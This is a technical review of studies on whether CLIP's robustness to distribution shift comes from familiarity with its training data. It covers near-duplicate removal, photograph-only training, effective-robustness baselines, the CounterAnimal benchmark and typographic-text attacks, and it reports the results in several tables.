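Duplicates explain very little of CLIP's robustness. When Radford and colleagues looked for test images in CLIP's training data, they found a median overlap of 2.2% across their datasets, with little effect on accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-exact copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the sketches with such copies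 and about 49% of the whole set, so the copies can have added only about 0.6 points to its overall accuracy. On ImageNet itself, duplicates favour the standard models, because ImageNet's training set contains copies of 2.7% of its validation images, while LAION-400M contains copies of 0.1%.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, are less sure that overlap is harmless. They object that OpenAI's analysis assumes duplicated images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. When they removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell. But the remaining images are probably less typical of their classes and therefore harder for any model, so the drop is weak evidence that CLIP had benefited from the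 overlap.

The 2023 study tested near neighbours more directly, by removing them and retraining CLIP. It measured similarity by the cosine between image vectors from an existing CLIP model. The procedure, for a test set such as ImageNet-R, was:

1. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and note its similarity.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test image than that.
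3. Train a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on what remains.

After this, no test image had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. The team also added ImageNet's training images, with simple captions, to every version of the training data.

| Training pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 50.2 |
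| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 59.6 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 46.9 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.8 |
| Close to ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 68.9 | 60.1 | 72.4 | 23.0 | 50.3 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 58.6 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.1 |

Removing near neighbours of ImageNet-R from LAION lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set by 3.4 points, and doing the same for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy there by 5.4 points. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than a standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would score about 14%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 hardly changed because there was little to remove, since LAION's images are no closer to these sets than ImageNet's are.

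### Training on photographs only

Removing near neighbours still leaves many other sketches for the model to learn from. In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove renditions altogether by keeping only the 57 million LAION images that their classifier marked as photographs, with 98% precision. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on these and compared it with models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photographic ones. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned sets.

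| 57 million training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The ratio between the photograph-only and random-sample scores stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the loss does not appear to shrink with scale. However, OpenAI's training set is seven times as large as the largest of these, and the ratio may not hold at that size.

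Effective robustness split the same way. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photograph-only models were as far above the standard ImageNet models as ordinary LAION models were. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the photograph-only models were much closer to the standard models.

The filter discarded nearly two thirds of LAION-200M as ambiguous, so it may have changed more than style, for example by removing more pictures from some classes than from others. That should have lowered accuracy on photographs too, but accuracy on photographs didn't fall.

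The two removal experiments seem to disagree because they removed different things. The 2023 study removed the near neighbours of all six test sets but left at least 11 million clear renditions in the training data. CLIP could learn what sketches look like from those renditions, and what dogs look like from photographs and the remaining drawings of dogs.

The amounts in the table also suggest that CLIP doesn't need very many renditions in its training data. The random sample contained at least 4.5 million, and the model trained on it scored 39.6%. Roughly tripling that number, to 13 million, raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. If most of the gain comes from the first few million renditions, removing a quarter of those in LAION-200M should lower accuracy only a little, whereas removing them all should lower it a lot. CLIP therefore generalises from some renditions to others that look fairly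 different, but it is much worse at generalising from photographs to renditions.

### Measuring robustness against both training sets

If familiarity affects accuracy on the shifted test sets, it should also affect ImageNet accuracy, which is the baseline for effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed this by comparing ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M. When plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models' accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was above the trend for ImageNet models. When the team instead used a test set built from YFCC images as the baseline, the ImageNet models were mostly ahead, so each group looked robust when the baseline came from the other group's data.

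Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both test sets at once. If *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on a test set from the other training source, the baseline is

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

The trend line becomes a plane, which the team fitted to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus β, the accuracy predicted by the fit. The team made a test set from LAION by matching captions to ImageNet's class names to assign labels.

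The table shows how the second test set changed the results. OpenCLIP here means downloaded models trained on LAION. The team did not use these models to fit the plane.

| Effective robustness (points) | LAION-15M models, ImageNet baseline | LAION-15M models, both baselines | OpenCLIP, ImageNet baseline | OpenCLIP, both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.42 | −0.03 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
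| ImageNet-R | +9.48 | −0.65 | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 | −1.10 | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 | +1.77 | +6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | +5.96 | 0.00 | +22.59 | +1.30 |

Almost all of the advantage disappears. The averages for the LAION-15M models are weaker evidence than they look, because the plane was fitted partly to those models, and a fitted plane tends to pass through the middle of its own data. One plane fits all three groups, which is stronger evidence. On ImageNet-R, the share of variance explained rose from 22% to 98%. The OpenCLIP models, an independent check, keep only 7.5 points of their 39.8-point advantage on ImageNet-R.

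Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. This holds under their definition of effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on shifted images than expected from its accuracy on test sets from both kinds of training data. But the LAION test set comes from a source full of renditions, so a model that does well on it should also do well on ImageNet-R. Controlling for accuracy on LAION removes the benefit of everything CLIP learned from the web, including what it learned about drawings, so CLIP may still be better than standard classifiers at recognising drawings.

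The method also works only when the training data is known, so it can't be used to score OpenAI's own models. The team left out ImageNet-A because adversarial filtering makes it behave differently from the other sets.

### Tests on which CLIP does worse

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal around the weaknesses of CLIP, whereas the usual shifted sets were designed around those of ImageNet models. The team collected recent iNaturalist photographs of animals and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they found the backgrounds on which a LAION-trained CLIP ViT-B/32 did best and worst, and kept the animal if the accuracies differed by more than 5 points. The set has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on "easy" backgrounds, such as vultures against the sky, and 5,926 on "hard" ones, such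 as vultures in a tree.

Every CLIP model tested, including those trained on other data, was less accurate on the hard backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 73.1% on the easy photographs to 56.6% on the hard ones, and an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 fell from 85.0% to 75.0%. A CLIP model of the same size trained on carefully filtered web data is a fairer comparison because it also scored 85.0% on the easy photographs. It scored 70.6% on the hard ones, 4.4 points below the ImageNet-trained model.

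CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is biased against ImageNet models, because its backgrounds were selected using a CLIP model. That model's accuracy fell by 30 points, more than any other model's, so CounterAnimal doesn't prove that ImageNet models are more robust in general.

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds, and so did models trained on filtered data. More data alone barely helped. A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M lost 20.9 points, and one trained on LAION's set of two billion images lost 20.0.

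The later paper *Concept Regions Matter*, discussed earlier, disputes that backgrounds cause the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that for two strong CLIP models the gap stayed at about 10 and 6 points even with a method meant to remove the background's influence. The hard photographs may also differ in pose, distance or viewpoint, since a vulture in a tree, for example, usually has its wings folded.

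Wang, Jia and colleagues found that CLIP averaged 11.8 points lower than standard models on images altered by synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks. This gap alone is weak evidence about robustness, because the same four CLIP backbones averaged 15.7 points lower than their standard counterparts on unaltered ImageNet images.

A test with printed words gives clearer evidence. The team wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet validation image. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and from 59.9% to 22.6% for the CLIP version. The words made CLIP choose the printed class for 40% of the images, while the standard network did so for 0.03%. The captions in CLIP's training data often repeat words that appear in the picture, so it probably learned to recognize them. Dreyer and colleagues also found that text in images misleads CLIP more than it misleads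 linear classifiers, though larger models and richer prompts reduced this effect.

### Is familiarity a fair advantage?

Someone who needs to classify sketches has little reason to care whether CLIP recognises them through a general ability or because it trained on millions of sketches. Broad training data is also one of the few things that have reliably improved accuracy under natural shifts, so Fang and colleagues recommend more work on dataset design. In the photograph-only experiments, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point.

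The source of CLIP's advantage matters when someone uses it on kinds of images that are rare on the web. If CLIP can generalise from photographs to any new style, it should handle them, but if it relies on having seen similar images in training, it should fail, as zero-shot CLIP nearly does on microscope images of tissue. A high score on ImageNet-R is good evidence that CLIP can classify cartoons and embroidery, but poor evidence that it can classify infrared images.

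### What this means for few-shot results

The text vector for "lion" reflects photographs, drawings and toys because CLIP trained on captions of all three. When a classifier is trained only on 16 ImageNet photographs of lions, its new class weights can lose the connection between a drawn lion and its name, even if the image encoder is frozen. Accuracy on ImageNet-R may therefore fall because the classifier covers fewer styles. SRAPF's results fit this explanation, since its retrieved web images helped mainly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

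Lost coverage of non-photographic images can't explain a fall in accuracy on ImageNet-A, where nearly all the images are photographs. Zero-shot models can also rank differently on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 63.4% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and 62.9% for a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The LAION model is 4 points better on ImageNet-R but 10 points worse on ImageNet-A.

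On ImageNet-V2, few-shot training usually raises accuracy and lowers effective robustness. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that part of this decline comes from the baseline used to measure effective robustness. Zero-shot CLIP is above that baseline partly because ImageNet is not its own training distribution, and training on ImageNet photographs removes that mismatch. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the model has become worse at anything.

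The same study also evaluated its LAION models after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Their average effective robustness was −1.3 points with the ImageNet baseline alone, but +2.0 with both baselines, no lower than for the zero-shot models. The fine-tuned models' lower accuracy on LAION's own images predicted most of the accuracy they lost under shift. These models were small, and the study did not test few-shot training.

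A direct test would give the CLIP model trained only on photographs and an ordinary LAION model the same 16-shot training on ImageNet, then compare how much accuracy each loses on ImageNet-R. If the photograph-only model loses much less, most of the ordinary model's loss comes from forgetting what it learned from non-photographic images in pretraining. If both lose about as much, the cause is more likely to be reliance on cues specific to ImageNet's photographs, such as texture.
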